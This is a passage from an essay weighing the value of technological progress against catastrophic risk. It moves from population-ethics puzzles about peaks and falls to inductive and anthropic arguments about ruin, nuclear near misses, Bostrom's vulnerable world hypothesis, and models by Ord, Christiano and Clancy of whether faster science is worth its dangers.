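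The total view and the average view both have implications that many people can't accept. On the total view, 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 0.001 for a million years would be exactly as good as the short peak, though their lives would be barely worth living. This is a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. If we average per year of life, a village of 100 people at a wellbeing of 3, who all died childless, would be better than any history in the table.

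A view that forbids sacrificing some people for the benefit of others can't rank these histories without knowing how the peak came about and how it ended. If earlier generations knowingly used up what their descendants needed to survive, they wronged the last generation, and no total would excuse it. Nor would any total excuse building the peak on slavery or conquest. If an asteroid ended the peak, nobody sacrificed anyone by ending it. On this view, the people who would have lived after the 500th year have no complaint, because they never exist.

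Parfit also identified a difficulty about the people who do exist. The last generation would never have been born if humanity had kept foraging, since different couples would have met and had different children. If their lives are worth living despite how they end, the peak has not made them worse off. One can reply that people have a right not to die through someone else's recklessness, even if they owe their existence to it. This reply is convincing for a generation that dies violently, but less so for one that is merely poorer than its grandparents.

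### Better than nothing, far worse than survival

On the total view, the lasting peak is worth 2,000 times as much as either of the other histories. Two people can agree on every fact about the short peak and still disagree about whether technology was good for humanity, because they compare that peak with different histories. If the comparison is with the foragers' million years, technology made no net difference, or produced a small net gain if the peak lasted slightly more than 500 years. Someone who compares the short peak with the lasting one will conclude that humanity lost 99.95 percent of the value it could have had.

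Neither of them is mistaken. The foragers are the right comparison for someone who wonders whether to regret technology as a whole. For practical decisions, survival is nearly always the better baseline, because returning to a world of 10 million foragers would now require billions of people to die. This leaves open whether faster progress makes survival less likely.

Murphy and Greer expect industrial civilization to end, but the species could survive. If 10 million survivors lived at a wellbeing of 1 for the rest of the million years, the total would be almost 20 trillion, or twice that of the long, modest history. Even if the fall lasted a century, with an average of 3 billion people living at a wellbeing of −2, it would subtract only 0.6 trillion. The peak would be a net loss only if people damaged the earth so badly that the survivors had less than about 6 percent of the wellbeing that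 foragers would have had. People who object to sacrificing some for others dislike totals because a century of such misery barely lowers them.

### Does it matter that the fall comes last?

Totals also don't depend on the order in which good and bad times come. Take five centuries with 10 billion people alive throughout. Their wellbeing might rise from century to century (1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3), fall (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1), or rise and then fall (1, 2.5, 3, 2.5, 1). Each history totals 10 trillion units.

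In *The Shape of History*, Masny asks whether improvement is better than decline when all else is equal, even to the point that the same people live in both histories, with the same wellbeing, but at different times. Many people still feel that improvement is better, and it is hard to say why.

Philosophers have long discussed the same puzzle about single lives, and Masny applies their answers to history. Some say that good things count for more when they come later, or that an upward pattern is good in itself. Masny argues against both views using an imagined world from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation dies without trace before the next is born. If storms happened to become rarer over time, each generation would have a better life than the last, but this history seems no better than the same lives in reverse order. It also doesn't seem to matter whether food tastes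 better in the second millennium than in the first. Others say that people can redeem a misfortune by learning from it. Masny replies that this may be true within one life, but that the lessons we have drawn from centuries of racial discrimination don't cancel what its victims suffered.

He then compares a history in which people become equal by luck, after discovering new resources, with one in which they start out equal and let equality decay. The second seems worse. He thinks this is because it is bad in itself when people fail to maintain valuable parts of their culture, such as equality, languages, works of art and shared projects like the fight against malaria. On this account, improvement has no special value, but it is typically better than decline because declining societies usually lose more of these things through their own neglect.

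A peak that ends in a fall is therefore not automatically worse than a steady rise with the same total. The order makes no difference if people lose only cheap flights and fresh fruit in winter, but their history is worse than its total suggests if they let universities close and slavery return. Extinction through carelessness would be the largest failure of this kind, since it would end every tradition at once, while extinction by an unavoidable asteroid would not be a failure. Masny thinks it plausible that a loss is bad in proportion to the value of what people lose, in which case a higher peak would make a careless end worse.

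His account raises a problem for Greer's society without technological progress. Keeping science alive means letting people do new science, which tends to improve things, so centuries without improvement would usually be a sign that people had let something valuable die.

Masny's historical example of a fall is Easter Island, where, according to Jared Diamond, the islanders used up their timber and other resources on giant statues and their society declined. The example is doubtful, because Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues (2024) studied the genomes of 15 islanders and found no sign that the population had collapsed before Europeans arrived. The well-documented disaster came in the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raids and smallpox devastated the island.

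Masny accepts that a declining history could be worse overall even if everyone in it had more wellbeing. But he doesn't say how much wellbeing a lost tradition is worth, so his account works best as a tie-breaker. It could decide between two histories worth 10 trillion each, but it would need extreme values to outweigh a 2,000-fold difference.

Masny ends with Compound X, an imaginary resource that would greatly improve life everywhere until it ran out. People could use most of it at once and then decline, or phase it in slowly and keep improving. He favours the slow course and thinks that fossil fuels, fertile soil and a mild climate may be our Compound X. The comparison leaves out what people make with the resource while it lasts. If a generation that burns coal also learns to make vaccines and solar panels, its descendants can still use that knowledge after the coal is gone. Using the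 resource more slowly would also have victims, just as slower industrialization would have had.

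## What a record without ruin can show about future ruin

How fast to use up a resource like Compound X depends partly on how likely an early end is. Many optimists think it unlikely, because most technologies have turned out well and civilization has outlived every prediction that one of them would destroy it. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Most past technologies did more good than harm.
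2. People warned that some of them would destroy civilization, and none has.
3. The next technology will resemble past ones in the ways that matter.
4. So the next technology will probably do more good than harm, and warnings that it will bring ruin are probably false.

Proponents of the spike view accept the first premise, and they also accept the second if it is taken literally. The third is harder to defend, because a list of past successes can't show that the future will be like the past. An optimist needs to explain why technology has turned out well and give reasons to think the explanation still holds.

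### Why most inventions are useful

Clancy offers three reasons in his newsletter, New Things Under the Sun. First, inventing takes work, and people rarely do it without expecting some benefit. They can use the invention themselves or sell it, and to sell it they have to make something others want. Second, research at the frontier takes ever larger teams of specialists. Someone with a useful project can recruit them openly, while someone who wants to hurt people has to recruit in secret. Third, progress gives better tools to people who try to prevent harm, such as satellites, wiretaps and tests of sewage for new pathogens.

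These reasons support the third premise better than a count of successes does, but they mainly explain why the typical invention is good. Drivers' demand for smoother engines did nothing to keep lead out of the air other people breathed. The need for a large team also doesn't stop a government from building a dangerous technology. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom didn't know what they were making. Many of the scientists who did know had joined because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first.

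Clancy himself lists unforeseen side effects, secret military research and authoritarian governments as exceptions. On the spike view, a few such exceptions could account for most of the harm. He also worries that AI could let individuals do research that now takes a team, which would weaken his second reason.

### A century of failed warnings

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor traces the popular fear that technology will destroy civilization to the years after the First World War. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. European civilization survived the Second World War. Landau-Taylor estimates that the war killed about 7 percent of Europeans,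 roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which armies fought with pikes and muskets.

Later generations feared fallout from cobalt bombs, nuclear winter, famine from overpopulation, the exhaustion of minerals, industrial poisoning and runaway warming. Landau-Taylor finds a common pattern in these fears. Experts describe something that would end civilization if it went far enough. Some of them, and then activists and journalists, claim on weaker grounds that it will happen within a decade or two. After twenty or thirty years, people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

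This is a good reason to ask for separate evidence about timing when somebody predicts ruin. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes further, finding today's warnings more interesting as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy. But a fear's origin doesn't settle whether it is justified, just as an anxious patient can still have cancer. Landau-Taylor avoids this mistake. He accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time and thinks people should judge each prediction on its technical merits.

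Some of the predictions on Landau-Taylor's list have not clearly failed. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) predicted that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, a period that ends in 2072. Landau-Taylor also says that smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 dissipated much faster than the models behind nuclear winter predicted. Pengfei Yu and colleagues (2019) found that the smoke cleared 40 percent sooner than a standard model predicted. But they also found that sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it from 12 to 23 km, the process that nuclear winter depends on.

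Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving the pollution problem, but he also mentions that most wealthy countries required the improvements. They would have had less reason to require them if nobody had warned about pollution. Programmers spent years before 2000 repairing software that stored the year as two digits, and when little went wrong, many people decided the danger had been a myth. It was probably exaggerated, since countries that made few repairs also had few serious failures, although some of them had few computers or used software that foreign firms had already fixed. A list of disasters that never happened therefore includes both false warnings and useful ones.

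*The doomers were right*, a blog post from 2025, argues that many warnings people now laugh at were partly correct. Critics feared that machines would take textile workers' jobs, that coffee shops would upset the social order and that books would weaken memory. According to the post, all of this happened. The author thinks the benefits were worth it, but adds that this is a modern judgement and that ancient people might pity us for how little poetry we can recite.

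The fate of the handloom weavers supports the first example. The post gives no evidence for its claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Its author also hand-picked the examples, just as people who list only false alarms do. A fair test would collect every prominent warning from a given period, including the forgotten ones, and check each against what happened. Even then, examples like these concern limited harms. They refute the idea that critics of technology are always wrong, but none of them correctly predicted that a civilization would destroy itself.

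But there have been few such predictions. Suppose there have been eight and all were false. Even if 30 percent of such predictions were true, the chance of eight false ones in a row would be 6 percent. Few people think the share is that high, but eight cases are too few to show that it is low.

### What a hundred successes rule out

Counting technologies instead of warnings gives a larger sample. Suppose that history contains 100 major technologies, each with the same independent probability *p* of bringing ruin, and that none of them did. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^100. If each success is worth 1 and ruin is worth −1,000, the expected value of the next technology is (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*.

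| Risk of ruin per technology | Chance of 100 technologies without ruin | Expected value of the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | +0.9 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 0 |
| 1% | 37% | −9 |
| 3% | 5% | −29 |

The next technology is worth having only if its risk of causing ruin is below about 0.1 percent. But if the risk were 3 percent, a record without ruin would still occur about one time in twenty. By the usual 95 percent standard, the record is therefore compatible with any risk up to about 3 percent, thirty times the highest acceptable risk. Excluding every risk above 0.1 percent by the same standard would take about 3,000 technologies without ruin.

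The record is still some evidence of safety. Someone who initially thought that risks of 0.01 percent and 1 percent were equally likely should, after 100 successes, give the lower one a probability of 73 percent. But that person should decline the next technology, because the remaining 27 percent chance that the risk is 1 percent makes its expected value about −1.8.

The calculation depends heavily on what counts as a technology. The United States has granted more than 12 million patents, and if each of them counted, the same method would put the risk below one in four million. That would be absurd. A new corkscrew could never have ended civilization, so its harmlessness is no evidence that weapons are safe. Only technologies that could have caused ruin are informative, and there have been few of them.

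The value of 1,000 for the harm from ruin is also arbitrary. If the harm is only 100, the threshold rises to about 1 percent. Counting the loss of all future generations would make the harm much larger and the threshold much lower.

None of this suggests that the real risk is near 3 percent for most technologies. We can tell that a bicycle is safe by looking at how it works, without any statistics. Examining how a technology works is also the best way to judge one that might be dangerous, and a record of 100 harmless predecessors is a poor substitute.

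### Nobody records a ruined history

The record may be even weaker evidence than these numbers suggest, because people can only look back on a past they survived. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this with a simple model in which a catastrophe happens with probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*.

If there were 1,000 inhabited planets, with *P* at 50 percent and *Q* at 10 percent, the catastrophe would strike 500 planets and people would survive on 50 of them. That would leave 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or 9 percent, had been struck. Observers who estimated the risk from that share would put it at 9 percent when it was really 50 percent. If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no observer would find one in their planet's past, however high the risk.

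*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applies this reasoning to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It concludes that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that would kill all observers.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. One might agree because of a story from the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, hears the shots and finds himself alive. Although he could never have observed his own death, he has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss, because he was far more likely to survive if they did. Similarly, a civilization is more likely to survive 100 technologies if each is nearly harmless.

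One side compares surviving planets with each other. They all have a record without ruin, whatever the risk, so the comparison can't show how high the risk is. The other side considers the chance that a particular planet survives 100 technologies, which is 99 percent if each carries a 0.01 percent risk of ruin but only 37 percent if each carries a 1 percent risk. Philosophers disagree about whether we should treat our own existence as evidence about the risk or take it for granted.

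The inductive argument fails whether or not we count our survival as evidence. Counting it multiplies the odds of the lower risk relative to the higher one by 2.7, which was not enough to make the next technology worth having. If we instead take our survival for granted, the record gives us no evidence about which risk is correct.

One way around the problem is to use evidence that isn't biased by our survival. Some people feared that particle accelerators could destroy the earth. The earth has long survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, but this is limited evidence of safety because nobody could have observed anything else. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, uses the date of the earth's formation instead. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before disaster could strike. The earth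 formed fairly late, which implies fewer than about one such catastrophe per billion years.

That result covers only dangers that also arise in nature. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut imagined ice-nine, a form of ice that freezes any water it touches. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, argues that we can't rule out ice-nine just because it has never formed by accident. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance would produce only a tiny fraction of them, whereas someone who understood water well could look for the dangerous ones directly. People usually invent weapons through this kind of deliberate search, so the absence of something in nature gives little assurance that people won't make it.

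Selection also hides only the disasters that leave no one to remember them. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed many people, but survivors in New Zealand would probably have recorded it. If *Q* in the planet example were 80 percent, observers would estimate the 50 percent risk at 44 percent, a small error. The absence of nuclear war is therefore ordinary evidence, as are near misses and smaller disasters. Smaller disasters need careful interpretation, because for heavy-tailed harms such as war deaths, many small cases are a poor guide to the largest.

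### Were nuclear weapons a good bet?

Nuclear weapons are the best test case because they came closest to causing ruin and because many people credit them with preventing it. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

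Scholars disagree about how close these incidents came to war. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites an estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. But Bostrom also cites Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, two prominent scholars of international security, who think the probability was consistently very low.

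The disagreement is hard to settle because we know roughly how many incidents there were but not how likely each was to end in war. If there were ten and each had a 7 percent chance of ending in war, the superpowers had about an even chance of avoiding it. At 0.5 percent each, they had a 95 percent chance. A false alarm that an officer catches is evidence both that a warning system was faulty and that a safeguard worked. An incident is most worrying when few other safeguards remained, as in North Carolina. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* calls all such estimates speculative, because the worst outcome has no precedent and tends to arise from complex systems that are hard to model.

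Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* (2026) acknowledges the false alarms but argues that nuclear weapons have saved far more lives than they took. It says the weapons made war between great powers suicidal and so prevented conventional world wars that could each have killed more than 90 million people. The essay also credits the nuclear peace with making possible the growth since 1950, including about 6 billion more people. That claim is too strong. The world's population grew in the 1940s despite the Second World War, so most of those people would probably have been born anyway.

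Preventing a world war would still be an enormous benefit. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would certainly have been a conventional war that killed 90 million people, and that a nuclear war would have killed 2 billion. In that case, the weapons reduced expected deaths only if the chance of nuclear war over the whole period was below 4.5 percent, or about 0.06 percent a year. Eighty years without a nuclear war since 1945 can't show that the risk was that low, because even at a risk of 1 percent a year, the world would have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding one.

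If Kennedy's estimate of the danger was right, the Cuban missile crisis alone made nuclear weapons a terrible bet. Waltz credited them with keeping the peace and would have called them a good bet. Mueller thinks the great powers would have avoided another world war without them. If he is right, the weapons brought little benefit, and even a small risk of nuclear war was too much.

Counting only what has actually happened ignores the risks taken along the way. If deterrence worked, nuclear weapons count as a large gain by this measure, even if humanity took an unreasonable risk to get it. A positive net effect so far may therefore be the result of luck.

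### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom generalizes this worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. We can't put a ball back, because we can't uninvent things. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks the balls drawn so far have been overwhelmingly good for humanity, but that we have avoided a black one by luck rather than careful policy.

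Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Nobody could have known then whether a bomb would be hard to make. It turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and a few people would always have been willing to destroy a city.

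Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have very different motives. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation far below extinction, at the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. By Cirillo and Taleb's doubtful figures, the wars of the Three Kingdoms would have met that threshold without modern weapons.

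Easily made bombs are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology could also give powerful states a reason to strike first. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers had so many weapons that could survive an attack, many of them on submarines, that a first strike was pointless. If submarines had been easy to track, each side might have attacked out of fear that the other would attack first. A third kind of vulnerability arises when millions of people each do a little damage. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary fuel use could have put the world on course for 15 or 20°C of warming.

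The last kind is an accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it wouldn't. Twelve years later, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom suggests we were lucky that the mistake was in the later calculation.

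Clancy's reasons offer little reassurance about most of these dangers, because only the easy bombs require someone who wants mass destruction for its own sake. Fuel companies sold people what they wanted, and the Castle Bravo scientists did not want to poison the islanders downwind.

A common objection to Bostrom's urn metaphor is that inventors don't draw at random. They look for useful things, and one invention can make another safer, as a vaccine makes a virus less dangerous. Bostrom acknowledges that the metaphor has limits and that a vulnerability can close once protection is available. But the same objection applies to the optimist's argument, which also treats past technologies as a sample for predicting the next.

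Another problem is that calling us lucky assumes the urn contains black balls. If it contains none, no luck was needed, and a hundred harmless draws are compatible with both possibilities. Bostrom regards the question as open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) try to quantify the risk if a black ball exists. Any such estimate has to assume something about the balls still in the urn, and the balls already drawn can't fully justify that assumption.

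The hypothesis also gives no date. Landau-Taylor's distinction between the possible and the imminent applies here, because a black ball we would reach in ten thousand years gives little guidance about what to do now. Bostrom argues that general protection against easy mass destruction would require real-time worldwide surveillance, though he accepts that such a system could make totalitarianism easier. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this remedy even assuming the urn holds a black ball. The risk could still be real even if nobody has found an acceptable way to reduce it.

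### When small groups gain the power to destroy

In Nielsen's picture of growing power for good and ill, an ordinary person or small group could cause a catastrophe once someone discovered a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method that people with a typical education could follow. Nuclear weapons don't qualify because the material they require is so scarce. Pathogens worry him more. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally made mousepox much deadlier.

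Nielsen also describes an imaginary planet whose inhabitants have never seen fire. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary flames, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. A little oxygen and a strong spark would start a fire hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the sand. The inhabitants could have a perfect safety record for thousands of years, and would be in danger only once they understood enough chemistry to start such a fire.

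He thinks people will probably discover a recipe for ruin one day if science continues under present institutions. He doesn't argue for this in detail because he thinks that would require conveying a whole scientific culture. He believes that people's intuitions about the question depend on their training, and that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much power lies hidden in matter. That may explain the disagreement, but it doesn't show who is right. Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on circumstances. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if a good defence against it already exists.

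The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a good reason to doubt that knowledge easily becomes destructive power. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and its best-known attack, with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed more than a dozen people. Developing and using such weapons was evidently much harder than knowing that they were possible. However, Nielsen thinks that developing them is probably far easier now.

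He also raises the main objection to his own model. Over the past four centuries, individuals have become far more powerful, yet violence between people has declined and life has become safer. He suggests that societies have protected people through better cooperation, institutions and norms, limiting the harm any one person can do in practice. If they can keep doing this, the growth of destructive knowledge need not end in disaster.

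But they would have to improve very quickly if a dangerous ability spread widely. Suppose ten groups can cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so each year. The total risk is 0.01 percent a year. If 10,000 groups gain the same ability, the risk rises to about 10 percent a year. Society would then have to make each group a thousand times less likely to use it just to return to the old level.

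## Whether faster progress does good if it also brings danger sooner

Faster research brings discoveries sooner both to people who could misuse them and to people who could benefit from them. The historical record can show that the world is better off with its inventions than without them. Whether the next inventions should come sooner is a separate question, because answering it means comparing two histories in which the same inventions arrive on different dates.

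### A year ahead of schedule

To work out what this comparison implies, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's quality of life as a curve over time. The value of the whole history is the area under the curve up to the date when humanity ends. A burst of progress that puts science, wealth and institutions one year ahead moves the curve one year to the left.

Suppose quality of life is 1 + 0.01*t*, where *t* is the number of years from now, and humanity ends after 100 years. Quality averages 1.5 over that time, so the total value is 150. If progress were a year ahead, quality would be 0.01 higher at every date, which would add 100 × 0.01, or 1.0, if the end date stayed the same. But if one of humanity's own inventions causes its end, that invention may also arrive a year sooner. People would then skip the first year of the original path and live through the rest, so the total would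 fall by that year's value, 1.005.

| History | Length | Total value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on schedule | 100 years | 150 | |
| A year ahead, same end date | 100 years | 151 | +1.0 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 99 years | 149 | −1.0 |

An asteroid or the death of the sun would come on the same date however fast we progressed. A nuclear war, the exhaustion of resources or the slow decay of institutions might come sooner if progress were faster. In this example, an extra year of progress is worth having only if there is at least an even chance that the end date is fixed. A smaller chance is enough if the future is much better than the present. If the last year would be ten times as good as this one, the possible gain is nine times the value of this year and the possible loss is the value of this year, so a 10 percent chance is enough.

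Ord's result is compatible with thinking that progress is much better than stagnation, and he doesn't claim that faster progress is bad. He argues that the evidence on child deaths and incomes, however good, can't show which kind of end humanity faces. Economists often avoid the problem by giving later wellbeing less weight simply because it comes later. Ord objects that this makes faster progress look good by neglecting the people who would lose the final year.

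The result also depends on the skipped year being good. Someone who gives farm animals enough moral weight to make total welfare negative today, and who expects further progress to end factory farming, has a reason to skip that year.

### Do the gains last?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that the benefits of faster progress fade in the very long run. He says progress and living standards have risen together because better technology improves people's lives at the time and helps them develop more technology. But Hubbert's point about doubling holds even beyond the earth. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would end up 10^86 times as large, and the galaxy contains only about 10^68 atoms. Progress must eventually slow almost to nothing, and people born after that will live in much the same way whether their ancestors reached that point in the year 3000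 or 3001.

Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 overnight. The 19th century would have been far better to live in, but the events that followed 1900 would still have happened, a hundred years sooner.

Suppose quality of life rises from 1 to 3 and stays there for a million years. Making this progress a year earlier, with the end date fixed, adds 2 units to a total of about 3 million. Raising the chance of reaching that long future by one percentage point adds about 30,000 units on average. Christiano therefore cares less about the overall speed of progress than about whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them.

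He accepts the ordinary case for progress if we consider only the next hundred years, or perhaps even five hundred. So much of his disagreement with other optimists is about how much distant descendants matter. Someone who cares mainly about their children and grandchildren can accept his whole argument and still want faster progress.

One reader replied that progress doesn't change when natural disasters happen, so a more advanced society would be better prepared for them. This is true, but the risk is small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If being a year ahead brought complete protection a year sooner, it would save at most 3.4 of the 3 million units. Man-made dangers could matter far more. If people faced a man-made risk of 0.1 percent a year until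 they developed a defence, getting the defence a year sooner would save 3,000 units, while getting the danger a year sooner, with no change in when the defence arrived, would lose as many.

### Clancy's estimate for science

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the benefits of science against one danger, viruses engineered as weapons. He leaves out the dangers of AI itself, partly because companies outside the traditional research system drive its progress. His model compares the world as it is with one where scientists stop work for a year.

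He begins with a parent who can choose whether to have the pause. Her child will be born just as small groups become able to make such viruses, which Clancy calls the start of the "time of perils". From then on, everyone has an additional chance *d* of dying each year. The pause would delay this period by a year and spare the child one year of the risk. If the child died, the grandchild would never be born, so the pause prevents an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes. But it also makes the grandchild slightly poorer and less healthy. (The child loses nothing, because science takes decades to improve most people's lives.)

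On Clancy's scale, a healthy year of life is worth 2 units and a 1 percent rise in income is worth 0.01. He estimates that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25 percent, which adds about 0.125 percent to the value of the grandchild's life. Longer life adds another 0.26 percent. The two gains total about 0.39 percent, so the pause is a mistake if 2*d* is less than that, which means *d* is below roughly 0.2 percent a year.

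The full model covers everyone from now on. Its main inputs are:

- Technology raises incomes by 1 percent a year. A one-year pause in science eventually lowers this to 0.75 percent for one year.
- Science is responsible for about 56 percent of the gains in life expectancy.
- The benefits take 74 years to reach the average person. Discoveries need 20 years to become technologies, which need another 54 to spread around the world. An engineered virus would spread within weeks or months.
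- The time of perils begins in 15 years, around 2038, and a pause delays it by one year.
- Each year there is a 2 percent chance that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide, so later effects count for less.

With these inputs, science does more good than harm if the added risk of death is below 0.1545 percent a year. A more realistic version, in which health gains shrink over time and the number of births stays constant, lowers this limit to 0.1315 percent, or a little over 10 million deaths a year at today's population. That is close to *The Economist*'s estimate of deaths from covid-19 in 2021.

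Clancy takes his forecasts from a tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and specialists debated the risks of catastrophe. For engineered pandemics, he uses the answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts. The table gives the results for the more realistic version of his model.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
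| Added risk of death per person per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Benefit of a dollar spent on science, relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added risk of human extinction per year | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 years of present world welfare | 95 years of present world welfare |

Without any time of perils, a dollar spent on science would do 69 times as much good as the gift. The experts' forecast lowers that estimate by almost a third, but even their figure for added deaths is less than a third of the limit. If engineered viruses could kill many people but not end civilization, faster science would be good on either group's forecasts.

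Counting the risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy's figures imply that a year of science is worth only 2 or 3 percent of one year of the world's present welfare. A one-year pause avoids a year of extinction risk, which the experts put at about 1 in 4,400 and the superforecasters at 1 in 625,000. The pause is better if the future beyond the present era is worth more than 95 years like this one by the experts' forecast, or more than 19,000 by the superforecasters'. Both thresholds are about five times as high in the simpler version of the model.

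Whether the future is worth that much depends partly on the discount rate. If the population stays level and incomes grow by 1 percent a year, a pause is worthwhile under the experts' forecast at any discount rate below about 1.4 percent a year, but under the superforecasters' forecast only at rates below about 0.05 percent.

Clancy prefers the superforecasters for three reasons. First, participants who best predicted other people's answers, and so probably understood the opposing arguments best, gave lower risks of extinction. Second, those who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural catastrophe 14 times as high as those who worried least. This looks like general pessimism, since AI doesn't affect the risk of an asteroid strike. Third, specialists' earlier forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022 seem to have been too high. Clancy adds up their middle estimates and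 gets 2.75 attacks, but there was apparently one. This third reason is very weak evidence, because even if 2.75 was the right number to expect, there was a 24 percent chance of one attack or none. The other two reasons are better, though people who predict each other well can still share a mistake. Clancy also expects AI to make biological weapons easier to produce, and AI has advanced a long way since the tournament took place in 2022.

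He gives the experts a 25 percent chance of being right. He then gives an even chance that scientists have already made the dangerous discoveries, in which case a pause would delay nothing, and an even chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6 percent chance that faster science isn't worth its risks.

Clancy declines to multiply this 6 percent by the size of the possible loss, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. As a rough calculation, 6 percent of the experts' extinction risk is about 1 in 70,000. A year of science worth 3 percent of a year's welfare can't make up for that risk if the future is worth more than about 2,100 years like this one. But Clancy also gives a 6 percent chance that the experts are right about the danger and faster science lowers it. If the two effects were equally large,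 they would cancel out. The answer therefore depends on whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period or only starts it sooner.

There is some evidence that faster progress could shorten the period of danger. Research funding in the United States rose quickly in response to AIDS and bioterrorism, and researchers ran more trials on covid-19 than its death toll alone would predict. The experts' forecasts also imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1 percent of humanity will fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent afterwards. But the experts didn't say how much of the fall they expected science to cause.

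### Does it help to get through the danger quickly?

Economists who model growth and survival use a distinction, introduced by Bostrom, between state risks, which come from being in a certain situation, and step risks, which come from moving into a new one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer people go without a way to deflect them, the more likely a collision becomes. The fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere concerned a step risk, because the test would have been equally dangerous in 1945 or 1955.

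In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, all the risk is state risk, and each level of technology has its own hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per year given survival until then. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years. Faster progress reduces *H* because people spend less time at each level. For example, 50 years at a hazard rate of 0.5 percent add 0.25 to *H* and leave a 78 percent chance of survival. If people get through the same level in 25 years, the chance is 88 percent. They might see the danger rise sooner and think speeding up was a mistake, even though it improved their chances.

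This result assumes that the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough for *H* to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, however fast progress is. Stopping progress doesn't help in this model either, because any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine the world going back to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

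But a stagnant civilization could last a very long time before a catastrophe ends it. At a constant hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving another thousand years. Many people would prefer that to a 50 percent chance of surviving forever.

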